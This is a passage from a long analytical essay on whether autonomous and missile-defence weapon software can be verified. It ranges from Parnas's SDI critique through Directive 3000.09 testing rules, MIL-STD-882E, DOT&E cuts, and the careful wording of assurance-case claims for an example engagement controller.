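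3. No realistic test before use. According to Parnas, nobody had ever installed a large software system without extensive testing under realistic conditions. Even minor changes to a military aircraft's software required ground tests and then flights that closely imitated battle, and some bugs still appeared only in combat.
4. No time to repair. Programmers flew by helicopter to Navy ships to fix software, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A nuclear war would be over too soon for that.
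5. Hard deadlines. A late calculation would be useless, and the amount of calculation would depend on the attack. Engineers normally plan for the worst case, but here they couldn't say what the worst case was.
6. Many independently changing parts. Most of the sensors and weapons would need complex software of their own, and different teams would keep changing it after deployment.

Parnas concluded that the builders would "never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

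He also explained why a few good tests reveal less about software than about older kinds of machine. In an analogue device working within its normal range, a small change in input produces a small change in output, so engineers can judge cases between two tests. In software, one extra track can send the program down a different path. Programs usually become reliable by trial and error, as users run into bugs that testers missed, but a shield against nuclear attack would have no such period of use before it was needed.

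### Why proofs would not help

In one essay, on mathematical proof, Parnas wrote that the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and that he distrusted long proofs that only their author had read. The most practical methods worked only for programs that do one thing at a time. In 20 years he had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it relied on extremely unrealistic assumptions. Machine-checked proofs such as seL4's have since weakened his objections about program size and errors in proofs.

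Parnas's objection about specifications has held up much better. A proof needs a specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy one for a battle against unknown weapons. Parnas wrote that even if he had a finished proof, he would not know what it meant. He made the same point about automatic programming, which he called "no help at all" without a specification that people could trust. AI agents can now write the code and the proof, but they can't find out the properties of a decoy that an enemy has not yet built.

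### The Eastport reply: test the parts

In *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas left, agreed with him about the designs then on offer. Contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an add-on worth less than 5% of the cost. The panel thought such designs were unlikely to succeed because they needed excessively sophisticated software that nobody could test adequately. Unlike Parnas, it proposed changing the design until the software was simple enough to build and test.

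The contractors' designs closely followed an earlier study whose model was a shared file of every track in the battle. The Eastport Study Group preferred small battle groups of nearby satellites that could each fight alone. Missiles move slowly compared with radio signals, so the farther apart two events are, the more time there is to coordinate the response. A group a few hundred kilometres across might exchange measurements every hundredth of a second, while commanders of the whole defence would need a summary only every second or so.

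Loose coordination wastes some shots, because two satellites may fire at the same missile. In the panel's preliminary simulations, satellites that chose targets from their own sensor data needed about 20% more shots than a perfectly coordinated system. The extra shots seem worthwhile if the alternative is software that nobody can test.

The greatest benefit of independent battle groups was that engineers could test one group and infer how the whole defence would perform. The panel pointed out that nobody had ever tested the whole US nuclear force at once either. If a type of missile had hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners could expect roughly 80% of such missiles to do so in a war, because one missile's malfunction doesn't normally cause another's. Engineers could also feed simulated attacks into satellites already in orbit.

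This reasoning works better for malfunctions than for mistaken assumptions about the enemy. Suppose each of 100 battle groups stops 80% of the warheads in tests. If their failures are independent, the groups together should stop close to 80% of a real attack. But all 100 may use the same rule to tell warheads from decoys. If the enemy's decoys defeat that rule, every group could fail at once, and tests against the Americans' own decoys would not have revealed the weakness. The panel wanted different suppliers to build different groups. That should help, but the 27 student programs for launching an interceptor showed that separate teams can make the same mistakes.

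The Eastport Study Group accepted that there could never be a full-scale test short of war and that software of this size would contain errors. Some coordination would still be valuable, such as deciding which warheads to attack in mid-flight so that no single area received too many. Engineers could hardly test this coordination directly and would have to rely on simulation, which the panel thought could "largely (but not completely)" replace traditional testing. The panel also didn't expect proof to be sufficient. It considered the code for releasing weapons a good candidate for proof, but thought keeping that code simple mattered more than being able to prove it correct.

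### McCarthy's reply: no law forbids it

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research who had developed ways to prove programs correct, thought Parnas and his allies were presenting a difficult task as an impossible one. In *Computing for SDI* (1985), a set of drafts from July, he wrote that no law of computer science prevents people from making a program reliable without testing it in war. Many existing programs dealt with emergencies too dangerous to stage. Engineers could prove parts of the software correct, have computers check the proofs, and run the rest in simulated battles harder than any real one. If they needed new methods, they would have time to develop them alongside the hardware.

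In a letter drafted on 31 July, McCarthy (1985) offered AT&T's telephone switching software as an example of a large system that had worked well from the start. It had 50 million lines and 14,000 connections between nodes, compared with an estimated 4,500 connections for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The figures were rough, since his notes from three days earlier put the telephone program at only about 10 million instructions.

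A bigger weakness in comparing SDI to telephone switching is that nobody designs telephone calls to defeat the exchange. *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002) listed six properties that make a system hard to design and test, including real-time deadlines and an intelligent adversary. SDI had all six, a fighter jet had four and part of a fifth, and telephone switching had one and part of another.

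AT&T's success does answer a different claim, made by Anthony Ralston, who saw no prospect of anyone writing 10 million correct lines of code. McCarthy was responding partly to Ralston in *Statement on SDI*, drafted in August 1985. Parnas thought that size made the problem worse, but he also wrote that SDI would be harder than earlier systems "independent of size".

McCarthy was right that Parnas had no law to appeal to. *Speaking as scientists*, a study of the debate, contrasts physicists, who argued from fundamental physical laws, with computer professionals, who argued from complex systems and how people produce them. Parnas was generalising from experience, so a counterexample could have refuted him, but it would have had to be a large system that worked on first use against an enemy trying to defeat it.

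McCarthy, too, conceded that the work might take great effort and a long time, that some large software projects had failed, and that nobody had fully explored the methods he recommended. In a December draft, he added that nobody could fully estimate whether the software was feasible until somebody proposed a definite system, which is close to Parnas's complaint about the missing specification. He also argued there that hardware had caused most past failures, but described this as an impression from reading newspapers.

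Parnas accepted that good engineering methods reduce errors and that people depend every day on software that probably contains some. According to Adams's 1990 thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, the two sides also agreed that the programme needed a design for the battle-management system before development began, a dedicated national test bed and a Strategic Defense Software Center.

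### "Cannot work" and "cannot be known to work"

According to Bowyer's *Video Review*, Parnas argued at an MIT debate about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a proposed missile shield, that it was "absolutely impossible for us to know it would work when needed". His later paper *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986) gives as the reason that nobody could verify the software by actual use. Both claims are about what could be known, and the shield might still have worked.

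Parnas also made a stronger claim in his essays, that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect 20 more years of research to change this. McCarthy's objection is strongest against this claim, since an untested program can be perfectly correct, but it does much less to show how anyone would find out whether a particular program is correct.

Bowyer summed up the debate as "We can't test it" against "We can build it", and judged Parnas's technical argument essentially correct. The summary is a little unfair to the Eastport Study Group, which wrote at length about testing. But the group's methods test how the parts perform against attacks the testers thought of, and Parnas's doubt was about attacks they had not thought of. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study for Congress with both Parnas and Eastport member Charles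 Seitz on its advisory panel, called dependable software "a formidable challenge" because realistic testing was so difficult. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work*, the study concluded that the shield would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" on first use.

How certain anyone needs to be that the shield will work depends on its purpose. Parnas took Reagan literally and reasoned that the United States could give up nuclear deterrence only if it trusted the shield. The Eastport Study Group did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, but thought they would be useful if they made Soviet planners less certain of a successful attack. McCarthy also argued that a deterrent does not need to be perfect. An attacker can't test the shield either, so even an unproven one may discourage an attack.

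This defence of uncertainty does not cover unintended engagements. A ship may be safer if its enemies are unsure whether its weapon can hit their missiles, but nobody benefits if the crew are unsure whether it will fire at an airliner. Developers who say that a controller will withhold fire in such cases need the kind of knowledge that Parnas demanded.

### The same premises for a point-defence weapon

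The example controller protects one ship and applies five written conditions, so it escapes some of Parnas's objections.

| Premise | Does it hold for the example controller? |
|---|---|
| Unknown targets | Partly. Enemies can bring new drones and decoys, but developers can measure friendly aircraft and airliners in advance |
| Unpredictable channels and surviving components | Partly. Jamming can cut the data link, but the controller can hold fire when data are missing |
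| No realistic test before use | Partly. Range trials and silent running are possible, but the enemy's real tactics stay unknown |
| No time to repair | Yes during an engagement, no between engagements |
| Hard deadlines | Yes, but developers can limit the number of tracks and measure the longest delay |
| Many independently changing parts | No for the controller alone, yes once it depends on other ships' sensors and weapons |

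The most important difference from SDI is that a point-defence controller can protect friendly aircraft by holding fire. SDI's software had no equivalent, because any warhead it did not engage would continue towards its target. A controller that holds fire may let a missile through, but it does not shoot anyone down by mistake. Developers can therefore make it hold fire whenever there is doubt about a target, and prove that it does so for every possible input, including any that an enemy devises on the day of an attack.

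Parnas's argument is therefore strong against a claim that the weapon will stop an attack, but much weaker against a claim that it never fires unless its records satisfy the five conditions. The argument is strong again when the claim is about the aircraft themselves, because the records can be false and an enemy can try to falsify them.

The chance to repair software between engagements is also less useful than it seems, because a fix can arrive too late. The Army corrected the Patriot's clock error during the 1991 Gulf War, but the new version reached Dhahran a day after the Scud struck.

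### The US homeland missile defence record

The United States never built the missile shield planned under the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), but it later built a much smaller one, Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), to stop a few intercontinental missiles. GMD's testers can fire real interceptors at real targets, so they have evidence that SDI's planners did not expect to have.

Realistic tests of GMD came slowly. It made its first intercept in 1999, but data from the test range guided the interceptor in place of the defence's own sensors and battle-management system, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. GMD did not hit a target of intercontinental range until 2017, in a test that the head of the Missile Defense Agency described as realistic, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*. The first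 successful test with more than one interceptor followed in March 2019, when two fired from California shot down a target launched from the Marshall Islands (Shephard Media, *US successfully tests anti-ICBM system*, 2019).

From 1999 to the end of 2023, about 12 of 20 intercept attempts succeeded. The interceptors changed over those years and the testers chose the conditions, so this success rate is only a rough guide to performance in a real attack. Even if all 20 attempts had tested the same system under the same conditions, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from 36% to 81%.

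Commanders can improve the odds by firing several interceptors at each warhead. With a 60% chance per shot, four shots would give

1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 97%,

provided that the misses are independent. That was also the Eastport Study Group's condition, and a design fault can break it. After a failed flight test in December 2010, engineers had to correct the problem and then show in further tests that they had, as Defense Daily's *GAO Finds DoD Report Offers Limited Insight Into GMD Testing Options* recounts. If every interceptor contains the same undiscovered fault, all four shots may miss.

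With only twenty attempts in 24 years, most of the evidence about larger or more complicated attacks comes from ground tests and computer models. In several annual reports during the 2010s, DOT&E warned that many of those models were not accredited for assessing performance, which limited what the ground tests could show. GAO has since recommended that the agency assess the planned replacement, the Next Generation Interceptor, with models that "fully represent stressing intercept conditions". As of August 2026, the new interceptor had not reached its critical design review, according to its maker, Lockheed Martin (2026).

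The agency also installed a long-range radar in Alaska in late 2021 without verifying that it could trigger GMD's interceptors, according to Breaking Defense's *Missile Defense Agency's long range radar tracks ICBM test target* (2025). In June 2025 the radar tracked a real target that flew more than 2,000 kilometres, and passed its data to GMD for a simulated engagement. The test provided live evidence about the radar and the data link, but not about an interceptor's flight.

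Interceptors from the Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system have destroyed targets in space, which is evidence against the view that nobody can build a missile defence that works at all. It is little evidence about whether the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) could have done its much larger task. No country has ever fired an intercontinental missile at the United States, so the tests still depend on the Missile Defense Agency's own assumptions about what an enemy would send.

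### Golden Dome

President Trump's Golden Dome plan returns to a scale closer to SDI's. The Congressional Budget Office estimated its cost at $1.2 trillion in May 2026. The programme's leader, General Michael Guetlein, said the estimate relied on outdated costs, according to Defense One's *Golden Dome defenders push back on $1.2T cost estimate* (2026).

Golden Dome's first tests concentrated on command and control. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's deputy, said they were meant to "validate software" and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*. This order fits the Eastport Study Group's advice to work on battle management from the start rather than add it at the end. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) reports that DOT&E had put Golden Dome on its oversight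 list by May 2025, shortly before the Pentagon cut the office's staff by half.

Tests of the links between parts help address Parnas's worry about many independently changing parts. Engineers can repeat these tests whenever a part changes, and can cut links on purpose to see how the rest of the system responds. His worry about unknown targets is harder to address. Testers can have separate teams invent attacks, as the Eastport Study Group recommended, and keep the details from the programmers. A system that handles many of these attacks deserves more confidence than one tested only against attacks its programmers knew about, though an enemy may still invent one that none of the teams thought of.

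## What military rules require before fielding

The main US rules for deciding whether to field an autonomous weapon are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive applies to the development, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not to mines, cyber weapons or unguided munitions.

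### The testing standard in Directive 3000.09

The directive requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A target drone that flies the same course every time doesn't adapt, so trials against it alone cannot meet this standard. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour and confirm that programmers can quickly update the weapon's algorithms for new data. These requirements apply to every autonomous weapon, however the Pentagon buys it.

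The directive ties "sufficient confidence" to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, and makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It doesn't define sufficient confidence numerically, so officials can't tell from its wording whether to require tests that rule out a violation rate of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Ruling out the lower rate takes a hundred times as many violation-free runs.

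### Two senior reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

Most new kinds of autonomous weapon need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

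| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, training and doctrine allow for it |
| Testing | Plans exist | Testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Corrections | Not on the list | Testers have shown that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
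| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a review |

Formal development begins at a decision called Milestone B for major programmes, and after the preliminary design review for others. At the first review, officials may therefore be judging a plan for testing software that hardly exists yet.

Four kinds of weapon need neither review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected
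- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed vehicles and ships, by engaging objects (not people) in sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed unmanned vehicles in the same way, again against objects only
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming

The example controller defends a crewed ship against missiles and drones, so it may fall under the second exemption, depending on whether the operator can stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. A working abort button would exempt the weapon from both reviews, but if the operator can only grant an authorisation and wait for it to expire, the weapon isn't operator-supervised and needs both.

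This exemption has a practical basis, since nobody could approve every shot in a massed missile attack. But a Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode seems to qualify too, and Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and the Pentagon's purchasing rules must require officials to document why the exemption applies.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the directive's section on testing. Congress included a provision on notification of these waivers in its fiscal 2026 defense act, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

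Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly officials apply the reviews. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through them. Official summaries of the directive can also mislead. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official cites the directive to support the statement that "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive permits autonomous weapons and requires only appropriate human judgment.

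### Retesting after a change

After a weapon's first operational test, the directive requires appropriate testing of "any further changes" to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features. Testers must use automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible, which suits software that changes often.

They must also look for new operating states. Suppose the example controller has three modes: standby, supervised and automatic. It can switch from each mode to either of the other two, which makes 3 × 2 = 6 possible transitions. Adding a fourth mode for use when the radar is jammed doubles the number to 4 × 3 = 12. Transitions can be dangerous. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the Patriot fired when soldiers brought a launcher from standby to ready.

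The Pentagon's testing director, DOT&E, decides how much testing each new state needs. A change to the possible transitions between states may require a new operational test of the whole weapon. Separately, a new version needs both reviews again if its algorithms, targets, mission or surroundings differ substantially from what the senior officials approved.

### The overdue revision

The 2023 text appears to still be in force in December 2026. In a June memorandum, the White House ordered an update by 3 September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published one.

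The memorandum calls on the Pentagon to pursue both "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification, two aims that may conflict. It does not specify whether a review by three senior officials counts as an unnecessary barrier. It also ordered officials to submit standard testing methods for national security AI by 3 October, for review before any publication.

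CSIS wants the update to define an autonomous weapon as "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands other weapons. The example controller would then itself be a weapon system, so its developers could no longer treat it as one component of a launcher. A controller sold for use with several launchers would clearly need its own assessment.

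### The law on simulation-only tests

A federal statute is stricter about simulation than the directive, but it covers fewer weapons. Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, as amended to the end of 2021, applies to major weapons programmes and parts of the missile defence system. Neither may go beyond low-rate initial production, when factories build limited numbers, until initial operational testing is complete.

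Under subsection (h), that test cannot be an assessment based exclusively on computer modelling, simulation, or programme documents such as requirements, engineering proposals and design specifications. The subsection doesn't mention code review or mathematical proof, but neither could qualify alone, because another section defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions. A controller checked only by code review, proof and simulation, however thoroughly, would therefore not have had an operational test in the legal sense.

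The word "exclusively" leaves room for simulation alongside field tests. The F-35's 64 simulated missions supplemented its test flights and did not replace them.

The statute restricts production more than use. If the Pentagon puts a weapon into operational use before the final production decision, the statute requires the testing director to report to the defense secretary and Congress as soon as practicable. F-35s flew in combat before their operational testing was complete.

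Many autonomous weapons fall outside the production rule. Five thousand drones at $50,000 each would cost $250 million, far below the procurement threshold for a major programme, which is in the billions. The law's definition of a major programme also excludes "middle tier" programmes, a fast-track route for prototypes and rapid fielding. If developers install a new engagement controller in a weapon already in full production, there may be no production decision left to delay. The directive still requires testing in all these cases, but the Pentagon can change the directive without asking Congress.

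### Manual 5000.101 and learned components

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.101, 2024) contains more detailed procedures for systems that use AI. It treats simulation as a complement to live data and refers testers to Manual 5000.102 for validating simulators.

One of its most useful rules concerns test data. Developers share most of their data with testers, but testers must also keep an independent set that the developers never see. It can't contain any item from the other sets, and it must include unfamiliar conditions. Suppose a classifier is right about 80% of new images and all the images it saw in training. If a fifth of the test images came from the training set, it would score

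0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 80% = 84%.

The manual also requires several measures of a classifier's performance. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Precision is the share of "hostile" labels that belong to hostile objects, and recall is the share of hostile objects that get the label. Suppose a ship sees 20 hostile drones and 10,000 friendly or civilian aircraft. Its classifier labels 19 of the drones and 50 of the other aircraft "hostile":

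accuracy = (19 + 9,950) ÷ 10,020 ≈ 99.5%
recall = 19 ÷ 20 = 95%
precision = 19 ÷ 69 ≈ 28%.

The first two figures look excellent, yet almost three in four "hostile" labels are wrong.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers an ordinary image classifier, but not a language model that helps choose targets or an AI pilot trained by reinforcement learning, like those that have flown the X-62A.

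Leaving learning systems out of the manual was honest if the methods for testing them weren't ready, but it means the systems with the least predictable behaviour have the least detailed test procedures. If developers replaced the example controller's five written rules with a program trained by reinforcement learning, they would still have to satisfy Directive 3000.09, but without the manual's guidance on how to do it.

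### Classifying the example controller

Directive 3000.09 also requires developers to follow MIL-STD-882E, the military's system safety standard. Engineers usually rate a hazard by its severity and probability. For software, the standard replaces probability with the amount of control the software has, because the probability that a software function will fail is hard to determine and cannot be based on historical data. The standard combines severity and control into a criticality index from 1 (most critical) to 5.

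| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nothing can reliably intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant: something else must complete the command | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: the software only informs decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
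| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A wrong "fire" output could kill people, so its severity is catastrophic. The controller belongs in category 1 if nothing can stop the shot in time, or category 2 if an independent safeguard can. The controller's index is 1 in either category, so adding an abort button would not reduce the safety work on its software, even though it might exempt the weapon from both senior reviews.

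The index would fall to 2 only if another system or a person had to complete the fire command and each hazard had redundant, independent protection. If an operator completed the command by choosing each target, the weapon would no longer be autonomous under Directive 3000.09. The directive and MIL-STD-882E define "semi-autonomous" differently. An operator-supervised weapon is autonomous under the directive, but its software may be semi-autonomous under MIL-STD-882E. A developer who calls a controller semi-autonomous should therefore state which document's definition applies.

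Each index has its own level of rigour, meaning a set of tasks:

- Index 1: analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety testing
- Index 2: the same without the code analysis
- Index 3: analysis of requirements and architecture, and in-depth safety testing
- Index 4: safety testing only
- Index 5: no safety-specific work

If developers leave index 1 tasks unfinished, the standard rates the remaining risk as high, and normally only a service's top acquisition official can accept it.

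Code analysis at index 1 would probably have found the missing freshness check on line 11 of the example, but it would be much less useful for the image classifier. Because the standard prescribes tasks rather than a result, a team could complete them all and still not know how often its controller will fail.

### Legal reviews and British policy

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires countries to determine, before adopting a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol and the United States is not, but US Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever the military acquires or modifies an autonomous weapon.

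Lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. The answer to the last question depends mostly on the soldier's choices when the weapon is a rifle. The example controller's software also affects the answer, so the lawyers need evidence from testers.

An average error rate won't be enough. Suppose the weapon attacks 1 in 10,000 civilian aircraft in tests that match ordinary traffic, but 1 in 50 of those with a failed transponder. The average hides the second figure because such failures are rare. If the testers report it separately, the lawyers might approve the weapon only for waters without civil air traffic. The lawyers also need to know:

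- which conditions the testers left out
- what the controller does when data are missing or late
- how far the target and nearby aircraft can move between authorisation and impact
- whether real operators managed to stop mistaken engagements
- which version of the software produced the results

The law protects civilians and civilian objects however the software labels them, so a proof that the controller fires only on tracks labelled "hostile" does not show that its attacks would be lawful.

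British policy on human control is about as flexible as American policy. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the UK's Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024 calls for "appropriate human oversight". A broader British policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". In September 2025, 42 countries supported "meaningful human control" in a joint statement at international talks on autonomous weapons.

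The American standard, MIL-STD-882E, prescribes tasks, while British safety standards require contractors to present a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. This at least makes the contractor explain why the completed work is enough.

### Cuts to the testing office

Several of these rules depend on DOT&E, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut to 46 staff in May 2025. He argued that some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year.

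GAO, Congress's audit office, published its findings on DOT&E on 30 June 2026. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that DOT&E had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of middle-tier programmes. By February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110. The auditors linked the staff cuts to weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability.

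Undocumented weaknesses are the most worrying. Commanders need to know about a weakness to work around it, for example by keeping the weapon away from civil air routes, or to decide whether an emergency justifies using the weapon anyway. Recording a weakness takes far less time than fixing it, so this part of the testers' work need not delay a weapon much.

The office has also removed its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). In August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Hegseth to demand an explanation. They called transparency about the safety and effectiveness of major weapons one of the office's most important functions. Much of the public information about the Navy's torpedo simulator and the F-35 simulator comes from such reports. Section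 4171 still requires the director to report operational test results for major programmes to Congress, but doesn't require publication.

### The case for speed and a new command

The Pentagon argues that slow approval is itself dangerous. In October 2026 Hegseth issued a directive to speed up work on counter-drone weapons, the same kind of weapon as the example. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the counter-drone task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy". *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version in November was aimed at the long approval processes for buying and fielding these weapons.

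CSIS makes a similar argument about autonomy in general, pointing out that Russia is using autonomous weapons in Ukraine and learning from each engagement, so waiting also has drawbacks. This is a strong reason to start trials early, but a much weaker reason to cut the office that examines the results. CSIS itself recommends experiments in US training exercises, along with systematic evaluation of how the systems fail.

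On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to deal with an acquisition system that isn't keeping pace with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). A memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command needs authorisation from Congress, and its planners want it to have acquisition powers and other "service-like authorities". According to the memo, the defense secretary is expected to delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the legislation.

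The new Autonomous Warfare Command would not fit neatly into the 2023 directive's division of duties. The directive assigns developmental testing and legal reviews to the military departments, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command. Other combatant commands must use weapons in line with their testing and approval, but don't have the same duties as developers. If the new command starts to develop or buy its own weapons, the overdue revision of the directive should add it to the organisations responsible for testing and legal reviews.

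## How to word a claim of verified behaviour

Officials who approve a weapon can't read all of its code or replay every simulation, so they depend on what developers and testers write about it. "The controller is verified" might mean that engineers proved an important property, or only that a demonstration went well. Developers can avoid this ambiguity by building an assurance case first and wording the claim to match it.

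Sparrow and colleagues recommended using the same kind of argument for autonomous systems that, they noted, the Pentagon already uses to field weapons containing explosives. Analysts must show that the chance of a catastrophic failure is very low, typically less than one in a million or one in 10 million, and nobody could run enough tests to demonstrate that directly.

### The parts of an assurance case

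An assurance case has five main parts:

- a claim, which is a statement that is either true or false
- an argument, which breaks the claim into smaller claims and explains why they add up to it
- evidence for each of the smaller claims, such as a proof or test results
- assumptions, which the argument needs but does not establish
- doubts that could defeat the argument, which safety engineers call defeaters

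*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces this structure to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who described it in the 1950s. Toulmin's version also has a qualifier, a word or phrase that shows how probable the claim is, and overstated claims usually lack one.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield et al., 2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a hardware test in which the controller fired late. An undercutting defeater is only a reason to doubt the claim, such as the discovery that a test supporting the claim used a faster processor than the weapon's.

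### A case for expired authorisations

Hawkins begins his example, an insulin pump that is "adequately safe for routine use", by defining each term. The same can be done for the claim that the example controller does not fire after its authorisation expires. "The controller" means version 4.2 of the software with its approved settings. "Fire" means that the command reaches the launcher, and "expires" refers to the time the operator set, measured on the ship's clock.

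The argument needs five smaller claims. D is the delay that the repaired authorisation check allows for, 200 milliseconds in this example.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check: every path to "fire" tests that more than D remains | Code review, static analysis and SITL | A later version could add a path | Supported for version 4.2 |
| Logic: if the check passes and the command arrives within D, the authorisation is still valid | Machine-checked proof | The operator may be able to withdraw it early | Supported if authorisations end only by running out |
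| Delay: the command reaches the launcher within D or not at all | None | The processor may slow down when it is hot or busy | **Unsupported: code review and SITL can't measure this** |
| Clock: the controller's clock agrees with the ship's | Code review of the time calculations | The hardware clock may drift over days of running | Partly supported |
| Build: the weapon runs the reviewed code and settings | Build history and a comparison of the files | The compiler may contain errors | Supported, apart from compiler errors |

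To support the delay claim, developers need to time the weapon's own processor under a heavy load. If they measure a delay of 350 milliseconds, they have a rebutting defeater and must raise D or limit the number of tracks. Even if every measurement is below 200 milliseconds, the longest measured delay may not be the longest possible. They could instead make the launcher reject any command based on a clock reading more than 200 milliseconds old. The argument would then depend on one comparison in the launcher rather than on every delay the processor might produce.

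Until someone verifies how quickly fire commands reach the launcher, the claim should include the time limit as a condition: the controller does not fire after its authorisation expires, *provided that* every fire command reaches the launcher within 200 milliseconds of the clock reading. The claim also needs separate conditions for the doubts about the clock and about early withdrawal of authorisation.

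### Ten items in a complete claim

A claim based on simulation needs more detail because its meaning depends on what the simulator contained and how testers chose the runs. The table gives invented entries for a claim about friendly aircraft.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Property | The controller does not fire at friendly aircraft |
| Software version | 4.2, with hashes of the program and settings files |
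| Method | SITL |
| Simulator version and accreditation | Version 7.1, accredited for studying attacks on friendly aircraft in clear weather without jamming |
| Scenario distribution | Random draws from a model of recent air traffic and assumed attacks |
| Runs and failures | 1,000,000 runs: no violations, 5 runs without a verdict |
| Confidence level | 95% |
| Assumptions | The runs are independent and the checker detects every violation |
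| Who checked | A test agency that did not write the software |
| Not tested | Jamming, bad weather, processor delays, new decoys |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing the file almost certainly changes the hash, so readers can compare hashes to confirm that the fielded program is the same as the tested one.

With no violations in a million runs, the zero-failure bound puts the violation rate at no more than 3 in a million. If all five runs without a verdict were violations, that limit would rise to about 10.5 in a million. Testers should report the higher figure unless they can work out what happened in those five runs.

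### Three overstated sentences

**"The system is verified safe."** This covers every hazard in every condition, which no evidence could support. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, passes on advice from two University of York researchers, John McDermid and Tim Kelly. Because no system is absolutely safe, they recommend arguing that "the risks are controlled". If the evidence consists of the code review and proof above, developers could write:

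> Code review and a machine-checked proof show that the source code of version 4.2 does not fire on an expired authorisation. This assumes that the clock is correct, that fire commands reach the launcher within 200 milliseconds, and that authorisations end only by expiring. Nobody has yet measured the delay on the weapon's processor. The proof does not show that a target is hostile.

**"No failures in a million engagements."** The sentence does not mention that the engagements were simulated or define a failure. With the entries in the table, it becomes:

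> In 1,000,000 simulated engagements, the checker recorded no attack by version 4.2 of the weapon software on a friendly aircraft, but five runs ended without a verdict. If we count those five as failures, the failure rate is below 11 in a million with 95% confidence, for scenarios drawn from the same distribution. The simulator, version 7.1, is accredited for this use only in clear weather without jamming. We did not test processor delays or new decoys.

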